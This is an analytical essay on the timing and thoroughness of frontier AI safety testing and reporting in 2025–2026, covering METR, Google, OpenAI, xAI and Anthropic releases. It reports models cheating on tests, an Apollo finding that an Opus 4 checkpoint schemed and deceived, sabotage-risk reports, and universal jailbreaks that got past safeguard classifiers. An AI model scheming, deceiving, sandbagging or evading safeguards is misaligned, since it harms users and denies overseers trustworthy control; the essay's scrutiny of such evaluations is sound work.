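OpenAI's argument about automated testing is better than its critics allowed, and METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is good evidence for it. METR's test suite had about 170 tasks, and human contractors had established times for most of them in advance. When METR learned of the bug, it could rerun the evaluations and have a draft ready within two days. Its automated monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by earlier models. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) also presents evidence that automated monitoring of a model's reasoning is more reliable when that reasoning is complex. This is encouraging because a model would probably need complex reasoning to do something seriously harmful.

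Computers don't speed up tests that involve people, though. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 participants, then questioned them again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. Automation could not have shortened that study to less than a week. OpenAI also gave experts and novices biology questions to answer, some with help from GPT-4o and some with only the internet. Companies can book participants early, as OpenAI did, but they still have to give them the model and wait.

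Automated tests also tend to be old. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 with attacks that people had written against recent models instead of having people attack the new one. It argued that the existing attacks were still hard enough to be informative, and it did not regard GPT-4.5 as a frontier model. On one set of these attacks, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o, compared with only 26% for o3-mini. OpenAI said o3-mini's lower score was to be expected because people had written that set specifically against it.

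If so, the 51% probably overstates how well GPT-4.5 resists attacks. Attacks work best on the model they were designed for, and none of these were designed for GPT-4.5. A new group of attackers might have lowered its score too. Reusing old attacks is quick and makes models easy to compare, but it is a poor way to find weaknesses specific to a new model.

Even METR, with its well-developed tools, did not finish everything. It did not have time to test properly whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would do better with OpenAI's own scaffolding, though preliminary results suggested that it would do worse. METR found no signs of deliberate underperformance in the 81 transcripts it checked, and said it hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main tests in future. It did not assess the model's alignment.

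Charnock and colleagues write that longer windows let testers design tests for the particular model, adapt and debug them, and run them again. The drawbacks they list are that the developer has to assign staff to supervise the outside testers and that a long evaluation can interfere with the release schedule. They treat time as only one part of access, along with how much of the model's inner workings testers can examine and how much the developer tells them. A week with a version that never refuses, visible reasoning and the developer's own results may well be more useful than a month with the ordinary chatbot.

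Having suitable tests already matters more than the number of days available. METR had fifteen days between receiving its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and publishing its report, and Apollo had twelve between receiving its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and the model's launch. METR could reach a conclusion because the tests it had built for earlier models still suited the new one, but Apollo would have had to develop new experiments to reach one.

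## Previews and versions released before a safety report, 2025 to March 2026

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released models before publishing reports on their safety tests, and OpenAI decided not to publish a report at all for one model. OpenAI said that it had tested deep research before releasing it and that only the report was late. Google said the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Release in 2025 | Who could use it | Safety report | Company's reason |
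|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, 2 February | ChatGPT Pro subscribers, at $200 a month | 25 February | Limited release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | All of Gemini's free users within days | 16 April, with the dangerous-capability results following on 28 April | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April | Developers, who could build it into their own products | None | "Not a frontier model" |
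| Grok 4, 9 July | Paying users and developers, then everyone for a time in August | Dated 20 August | None on record |

### Deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report on what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3 more than two months before OpenAI launched o3. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. That was about twice the score of any other model OpenAI listed, although deep research could use the web and a programming tool.

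OpenAI launched deep research without a system card. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), it promised "even more rigorous testing" over the coming weeks and said it would offer the tool to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan in about a month if the checks went well. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, asked whether this meant the company had run its automated tests but not yet had people attack the model. A day after the launch, OpenAI added a note saying it had already run its Preparedness Framework tests on the version of o3 behind the tool and rated it Medium risk. It said it would publish a system card when Plus users got access.

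Mowshowitz asked OpenAI about this and reported in *We're in Deep Research* that the company tested models before even a limited release, but believed its duty to share the results began only when Plus subscribers, free users or outside developers got the model. Mowshowitz thought the duty should begin earlier, because anyone could pay the $200.

The delayed card, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), reported that deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. In biology, several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Reaching that level would have meant a High rating, which would have blocked the release unless safeguards lowered it. In one important test, the version with safety training reliably refused a set of detailed questions about making biological weapons that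 the version without it could partly answer.

OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its main tests before the Pro launch and used the weeks before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". So most of the testing was probably complete but unpublished when Pro launched, while some ran alongside public use. The card doesn't give dates for individual tests or identify the risks OpenAI went back to. It also leaves Brundage's question open, because it describes outside experts attacking the model but not when they did so.

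OpenAI staged this release fairly well. It limited each subscriber to 100 queries a month, kept testing, and made the next step depend on the results. But its publication rule was bad, because for three weeks the public did not know how close the company thought its models were to the High threshold.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as its most capable model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". According to Doshi, Google had already run safety tests, and it wanted to let a limited number of people try the model, learn from their feedback and publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's statement, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's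 hands asap".

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out 22 days after the release. It included scores for ordinary content safety, such as how often the model broke Google's rules, but no results for dangerous capabilities. Google said a report on those was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager", Fortune reported.

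Google added the missing results on 28 April. They showed that the model had not reached any of Google's capability thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels", but had reached a warning level for helping with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking tests, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

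It is unclear whether Google had these results when it released the model. In its April card, Google listed the dangerous-capability tests among those "held prior to release". In the 9 May version, it dropped "prior to release" and described these tests separately. This may only be an editing change. But when a spokesperson described the pre-release testing to Fortune on 2 April, they named "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which are separate from the dangerous-capability tests in Google's card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) published that statement a week later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, when there was still no card.

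Google also had an argument for release that did not depend on finishing these tests. It sets each warning level well below the corresponding critical level. If a model stays under the warning level, Google assumes that the models it develops before its next regular round of tests will stay under the critical one. Google wrote in May that, on this basis, its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

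The prediction was correct, and the gap between the two levels worked as intended. But the method relies on gradual progress between rounds of testing, and Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins". Results from a predecessor are least reliable when the new model is an unusually large advance. Google's own policy calls for extra tests after exceptional jumps in ability.

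Google used the same reasoning for the updated version it released on 6 May. It repeated some of the hacking tests because the March version had reached the warning level for hacking. For its other critical levels, it relied on the March results. This was a sensible use of limited testing time, but it means that most of the dangerous-capability results in the May card come from the March version.

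For months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, Google did not answer questions about whether it had given the model to government testers. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AISI only after the release, so AISI's tests could not have affected the decision to release it.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in 2024, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). The pledges were voluntary, and laws requiring a report by launch came later. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments had played in assessing them. The parliamentarians wrote that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not free Google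 from its obligations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This was accurate, but Google did not give the order of events.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its reports, and to name the outside testers and the exact dates of their tests. The last request is the most useful, because it took five months to learn that AISI got the model late, and those dates would have shown this sooner. Google later improved its timing. When it released Gemini 3 Pro later in 2025, it published the model card the same day (Willison, 2025).

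### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI launched those two models, with a system card, two days later.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for dangerous capabilities. If GPT-4.1 is worse than o3 at everything that matters for building a weapon, and OpenAI has tested o3 thoroughly, then a second full set of tests would add little. Being worse on "many benchmarks" is weaker evidence, but it gives some support to the same conclusion.

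The argument fails for safeguards, because how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests depends on its own training, and a less capable model can be easier to trick. A developer couldn't learn from OpenAI's o3 results how GPT-4.1 would respond to a jailbreak. OpenAI had also published a full card in February for GPT-4.5, which it didn't regard as a frontier model either.

OpenAI's decision to exempt GPT-4.1 also doesn't fit the rule it gave Mowshowitz in February, that opening a new model to developers created a duty to share safety information, because developers had access to GPT-4.1 on its first day. OpenAI had exempted deep research because few people had it, but it exempted GPT-4.1 because other models were stronger.

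Because there was no report, outsiders could not tell which dangerous-capability tests OpenAI had run on GPT-4.1, if any. A developer can publish some safety results without a full card. In July 2025, OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page, gave updated results for nine models on harmful content, jailbreaks and similar matters, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Those are the tests that another model's results can't replace, so a page like this is a reasonable minimum for a model that really is behind the frontier.

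### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025 to developers and paying subscribers. The company presented the model as the best in the world on several benchmarks, so it could hardly have called it "not frontier". It published no safety report at launch. It had not done so for its previous model either: the Future of Life Institute found no relevant card for Grok 3.

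xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. That is the date of the last update, so an earlier version may have existed, but TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report. During August xAI also made Grok 4 free for a limited time to all users of Grok and X, as Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* (2025) recorded.

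Grok 4 seems to have launched without some of its safeguards. An outside tester found its safeguards weak on 10 and 11 July. By 15 July the tester had noticed that xAI was blocking some chemical and biological questions with what looked like simple keyword filters, according to updates to *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). This is one outsider's observation, but if it is right, xAI cannot have tested the public service's full set of safeguards before launch, because some of them did not exist yet.

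xAI later reported that its models refused almost all harmful requests even without filters, answering none by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called xAI's claims dubious and complained that the company had not explained what its filters were or how well they worked. xAI introduced its standard refusal test in the Grok 4 card. Whether it had run that test, or any test of dangerous capabilities, before 9 July is not on record.

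### Labels and the number of users

A label such as "experimental" is supposed to justify weaker reporting on the grounds that less can go wrong. How much can go wrong depends mainly on how many people have the model and what they can do with it. By this standard, Google's label was the least justified of the three. It might have been fair for the first day or two, when Google could still describe the release as limited, but not once every free user had access. Google's next label, "preview", did not reduce the audience either.

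OpenAI's description of deep research as a limited release was much more accurate, given the $200 price and the monthly cap. A small audience limits how many people a badly behaved model can mislead and makes suspicious use easier to spot. It gives less protection against someone who wants help with a weapon, since a single such user could cause the harm and the price is unlikely to deter them.

"Not a frontier model" is a claim about ability, so it needed support from test results, which OpenAI chose not to publish. A small audience would not have been evidence for the claim, and GPT-4.1's audience was not small anyway, since developers put the model into their own products, whose users might never have heard of it.

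### How the same model can score higher

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models, for which it has relied on test results from the ordinary versions. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes the Pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary thinking model run with "parallel test time compute", which roughly means that the system works on several attempts at once before it answers. OpenAI has not published exactly how it combines the attempts.

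Extra attempts help because a language model's output is partly random, so its answers vary. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right one time in five has an 89% chance of finding the answer at least once in ten tries, without any change to its weights.

The system still has to pick the right answer from the ten. It can choose the most common one or have a model compare the attempts. Picking is easy when the answer can be checked, as with code that either breaks into a computer or doesn't, and harder for advice on a laboratory procedure.

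Real gains are smaller than the formula suggests, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. Deep research, with web access, solved about 30% of professional-level hacking challenges on a single try and 70% when OpenAI counted a success in any of twelve. Independent tries at equally hard challenges would have given more than 98%. (Both real figures are inflated, because the model sometimes found published solutions online.)

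The gain varies a lot between tasks. In its April card, Google listed xAI's Grok 3 at 77.3% on a mathematics competition with one attempt and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about office documents, found that GPT-5.5's heaviest Pro mode scored only about four percentage points higher than its lightest thinking mode and took almost seven times as long to respond.

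### Are tests of the ordinary model enough?

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, saying the underlying model was the same. Brundage objected that a system card should cover the whole system, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, it should say so.

That August, OpenAI did say in the GPT-5 system card that it had not repeated its safety evaluations on the Pro version because results from the thinking model were "strong proxies" for it. Another argument for this position is that anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask it the same question many times and have it choose the best reply, which comes fairly close to building a Pro version. A company should therefore release the ordinary model only if it is safe when used this way, in which case the Pro version should be safe too.

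That argument holds only where the tests of the ordinary model allow for repeated attempts. OpenAI's hacking tests for deep research did this by counting a problem as solved if any of twelve tries succeeded. This scoring assumes that a successful try is always picked when there is one, so a Pro version making the same number of attempts would be unlikely to score higher. But a biology test that takes one answer per question can understate what the Pro version would score.

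OpenAI recognised the problem in the same GPT-5 card. It ran its biology evaluations on the Pro version as well, explaining that parallel computing could raise some scores and that the thinking model was already near the High threshold. This was the right decision, and it implies a sensible rule that results from the ordinary model are good enough when it is clearly further below the threshold than the Pro setting could raise it. To apply that rule, however, a company must test some Pro versions to learn how much the setting adds. Mowshowitz went further in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, arguing that OpenAI should run its Preparedness Framework tests only on the Pro version unless time was short. This is the more natural starting point, because a threshold concerns the most a system can do.

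Refusals need to be tested separately on the Pro version, because tests of the ordinary model cannot show whether choosing among several attempts makes the final answer more or less safe. If a model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one nearly 10% of the time. Whether the user sees it depends on how the system chooses among the attempts. A selection step that picks the most complete answer could favour the unsafe one, while a step trained to avoid harm could make the Pro version safer than the ordinary model.

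OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The page introducing its system card names the Instant and Thinking versions but not Pro. In early 2026 two outside researchers meant to test the Thinking version on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, but ran Pro by mistake. The error cost about $6,000 in computing. Pro did considerably better than they had expected. On questions about reading scientific figures, it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months after GPT-5.2, even though Opus had tools and Pro did not.

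The result is a problem for OpenAI's argument because it suggests that the Pro setting can make a noticeable difference in biology, where OpenAI had thought Pro worth testing separately four months earlier. However, this was only one part of one benchmark, and reading figures is far from making a weapon. OpenAI was also already applying its High-level biology safeguards to these models by then, so knowing Pro's exact score was less urgent.

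When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, it published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but no separate card for Pro. The same two researchers wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work and that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations. They added that nobody had commented on the problem before.

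The researchers corrected their post after readers pointed out OpenAI's earlier statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. They acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had criticised it then, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation rather than a separate, untested model. They still recommended that a small independent team test such versions soon after release. They had thought from the start that GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

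The corrected complaint, which is narrower and stronger, is that OpenAI had published no safety evaluations of the Pro version of either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It had tested the underlying model and may have tested Pro privately. When it launched GPT-5.4 Pro, it published scores only on some general capability benchmarks. Google had handled a similar product, Deep Think, differently. In this mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. When Google announced the mode in 2025, it said it was "taking extra time" for more frontier safety evaluations, SecurityBrief Asia reported. It published a separate model card on 1 August.

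OpenAI moved partway towards this approach with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It still generally treated the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for the Pro version's. But the *GPT-5.5 System Card* says that OpenAI evaluated Pro separately when Pro's setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

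## Releasing under stricter safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out, 2025 to early 2026

By 2025 the strongest models were so close to some capability thresholds that companies could no longer tell from the tests they could finish before launch whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, began treating such models as if they had crossed the threshold and releasing them with the safeguards required at that level. Anthropic first did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

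Anthropic's own rules required this. They grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for every model the company had released so far. ASL-3 was for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was far enough below this threshold. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4. If testing was too unfinished or ambiguous to show this, the company therefore had to use the stricter safeguards.

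### What the biology tests of Opus 4 showed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 describes the most informative test, a trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, though every participant still made critical errors.

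| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
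| Getting dangerous DNA orders past screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | No complete design |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model had been |

The trial result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic rightly decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rely on. An average from ten or fewer people can easily be off by three percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have put the ratio above 2.8.

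The trial also could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. When the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan scores only 4 times as much, so no result could have reached 5 times. Anthropic's alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, could not have been met either if it means the gap between the two groups' scores.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. But it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable.

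Some of the quicker tests had stopped being useful. The research group Epoch AI found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk. Low scores on these tests used to be good evidence that a model was safe, but high scores are weak evidence of whether someone could use it to make a weapon. That left slow studies with human participants, which few companies had run. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, listed such a study only for Anthropic.

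The weakest decision in this launch was to put Sonnet 4, released the same day, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, and under Anthropic's own rules a model with scores in that range needs further evaluation. In the planning trial it scored 1.70 times the control group, comfortably below the threshold, but Anthropic had tested an earlier checkpoint that it thought was probably less capable than the final model. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the results to change its decision. It may well have been right, but the precautionary rule was meant for cases like this, where testing was incomplete.

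### The protections Anthropic switched on

Anthropic could release Opus 4 on schedule because it had started preparing months earlier. After launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stated that the company was "still evaluating" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level and might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model didn't. In the terms used earlier, this was an announced concurrent release.

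The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's responses and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material as it appeared. Slower monitors looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, watched forums where people traded them, and planned to fix any serious weakness within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

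Anthropic aimed these safeguards mainly at universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many questions. It reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who extracts one answer gains little. It said it was not trying to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula for sarin.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would take a long time, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing. About a week before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to defend against. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously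 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it is hard to see it as minor when it came just before the standard first applied to a model.

At launch, the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on British and American government institutes instead, while a US nuclear agency tested for nuclear risks and kept its results secret. Anthropic had some other safeguards for chemical risks. Its focus on biology is defensible because a pandemic could kill far more people, but its tests and new protections for chemical weapons were limited.

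### Ruling out the next level

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic had to be confident that the model was well below ASL-4, for which it had no safeguards ready. A model would reach the ASL-4 threshold for weapons if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example to design a new weapon.

Anthropic had three kinds of biological evidence for this:

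- On questions about unusual engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the previous model. Anthropic had no pass mark for this test and treated the result as weak evidence.
- On six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the lower limit in four. Some of the higher scores came from answers the models already knew or found in the literature.
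- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions that never refuse, and found Opus 4 about as capable as its predecessor.

All of this supports the same conclusion, which was probably correct, but it is not much evidence for a step on which the whole release depended. Much of it also compares Opus 4 only with the previous model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Anthropic warned that the engineering questions could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

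Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, found a related problem on launch day. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. By May 2025 Anthropic's policy had a general ASL-4 threshold but no such evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define the threshold. The main list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from it did.

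Although companies should be able to revise a plan they wrote two years earlier, keeping this promise would have made the ASL-4 decision easier to check, because Anthropic would have had to say in advance which results would be worrying. A reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic had never determined that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, only that it might have, so perhaps the promise did not yet apply. A precautionary rating can leave it unclear which other commitments apply.

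### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High for biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution. In February, it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of that ability. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, ran automated monitors on conversations, and could suspend accounts.

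In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to hacking. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, High for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It monitored use for signs of attack, sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model, and set up a "trusted access" programme through which security professionals could verify who they were. (A watchdog group later complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required, which OpenAI denied.)

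Safeguards are harder to design for hacking than for biology. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with every step of making a pathogen, so a filter can block such requests without affecting many legitimate users. But a programmer trying to fix a security flaw asks much the same questions as someone trying to exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also stop many defenders, which is why OpenAI needed to know who was asking. The protection therefore depends on how well the company checks identities and keeps accounts from being stolen or shared.

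### Where the reasoning holds

The case for releasing this way is that if Anthropic's classifiers reliably block help with biological weapons, it matters much less whether Opus 4 could have given that help. Unneeded caution also has only modest downsides, since it uses some extra computing and blocks some legitimate requests. Waiting for a conclusive study could delay a useful model for months, and during that time nobody would learn how the safeguards perform in real use.

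This works for Opus 4 and biology because safeguards aimed at that danger existed before the launch. It doesn't work for every danger. Under the policy in force in May 2025, for instance, Anthropic could test for serious cyberattack abilities before or after deployment, and it had set neither a threshold nor required safeguards for them. Treating a model as if it had those abilities would therefore not have triggered any required safeguards.

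Misalignment is the most difficult case because classifiers of this type stop a user from getting dangerous answers but do little about a model that itself deceives its users or sabotages its developer's work. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it "schemes and deceives at such high rates", according to a line from Anthropic's system card quoted by a commenter on Obsolete's post. Anthropic ran its own alignment assessment but did not bring Apollo back to test the final model. After Apollo's warning, an outside test of the released version would have been well worth a delay.

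There was also little to rely on elsewhere in the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

Anthropic tried a precautionary approach to misalignment. If a model could do the full job of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic's policy required a written explanation of how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it wrote a "sabotage risk report" anyway. This was better than relying on a shaky judgement, but a report does not block a release by itself, and the public version came out on 10 February, five days after the launch.

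### How the safeguards held up

In the first tests, Anthropic repeated its biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, and the safeguards blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 had given without them. These results were limited because the prompts were simple, openly dangerous requests, which a serious attacker would disguise.

Outsiders who attacked the classifiers before launch found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found ways to fix them. In the pre-launch bounty programme, the classifiers were protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic opened the programme to Opus 4 only after releasing that model. The difference in models matters less than it would in a test of refusals, because the classifiers are separate from the model. But a more capable model may still be better at following disguised instructions, so the result did not fully apply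 to Opus 4.

The UK's AISI has since done some of the most useful testing. It found weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and by September 2025 it had sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to fixes. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took experts more than seven hours on one model, up from about ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack triggered many warnings while it ran, so a company that monitors accounts for repeated warnings has a chance to catch it.

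These safeguards are therefore a real obstacle, but a skilled and patient attacker can overcome them. Seven hours would deter most people who are merely curious, and every attempt carries some risk of detection. A company must still care what its model can do, because if the model could take a novice all the way to a working biological weapon, even one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. The precautionary approach gives the most protection when a model is near the threshold, and less as later models move further beyond it.

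### From thresholds to regular reports

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would continue evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Nine months later, when it announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

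The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), moved the emphasis from a yes-or-no decision about each model to the Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together. Anthropic still had to say whether it thought a model had crossed a threshold. But the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under these rules, explains that Anthropic may analyse this in less detail when it already has suitable safeguards in place, which makes the reasoning behind the Opus 4 release a standing practice.

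Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to finish assessing a notably more capable model before deploying it. Risk Reports instead follow a regular schedule, so a launch doesn't wait for one. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of what has changed, normally in the system card. Otherwise it can cover the model in the next report. For internal models, the 30-day limit starts when Anthropic itself determines that the risk is greater, which may be some time after staff began using the model.

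Outside review can also come late. Reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of when the company's board receives it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic also allowed a report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Because companies release new models every few weeks, a published report could leave out the newest one.

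This arrangement has advantages. A six-month laboratory study can inform a Risk Report even if it could not have been finished before a launch. Anthropic must also review the internal deployments it made between reports and say whether they still seem reasonable. Because the reports cover all models together, a series of upgrades that are each too small to trigger a full assessment is less likely to go unnoticed. However, the reports can't stop a release that has already happened.

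### The complaint that Anthropic loosened its commitments

Version 3.0 drew its most serious criticism for removing language about pausing. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that removing this language broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

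In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agreed that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They were less alarmed than some other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because the old commitment already had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than this and not correcting them.

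Anthropic mainly replied that if one company paused alone, less careful developers could end up in the lead. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that, and the old wording was valuable because it told outsiders when to expect a pause.

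Williams and Freund eventually took a fairly positive view. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, and no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They thought it was better for the company to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

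The honesty argument is good, but it leaves a gap in the reasoning behind the Opus 4 release. Anthropic could accept uncertainty about ASL-3 because it had ruled out ASL-4. Under the old policy, failing to rule out ASL-4 would have blocked the launch, since Anthropic had never defined the safeguards for that level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could instead explain in a report why it thought the benefits justified going ahead.

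## Laws and government programmes that set when testing must happen, 2025 to 2026

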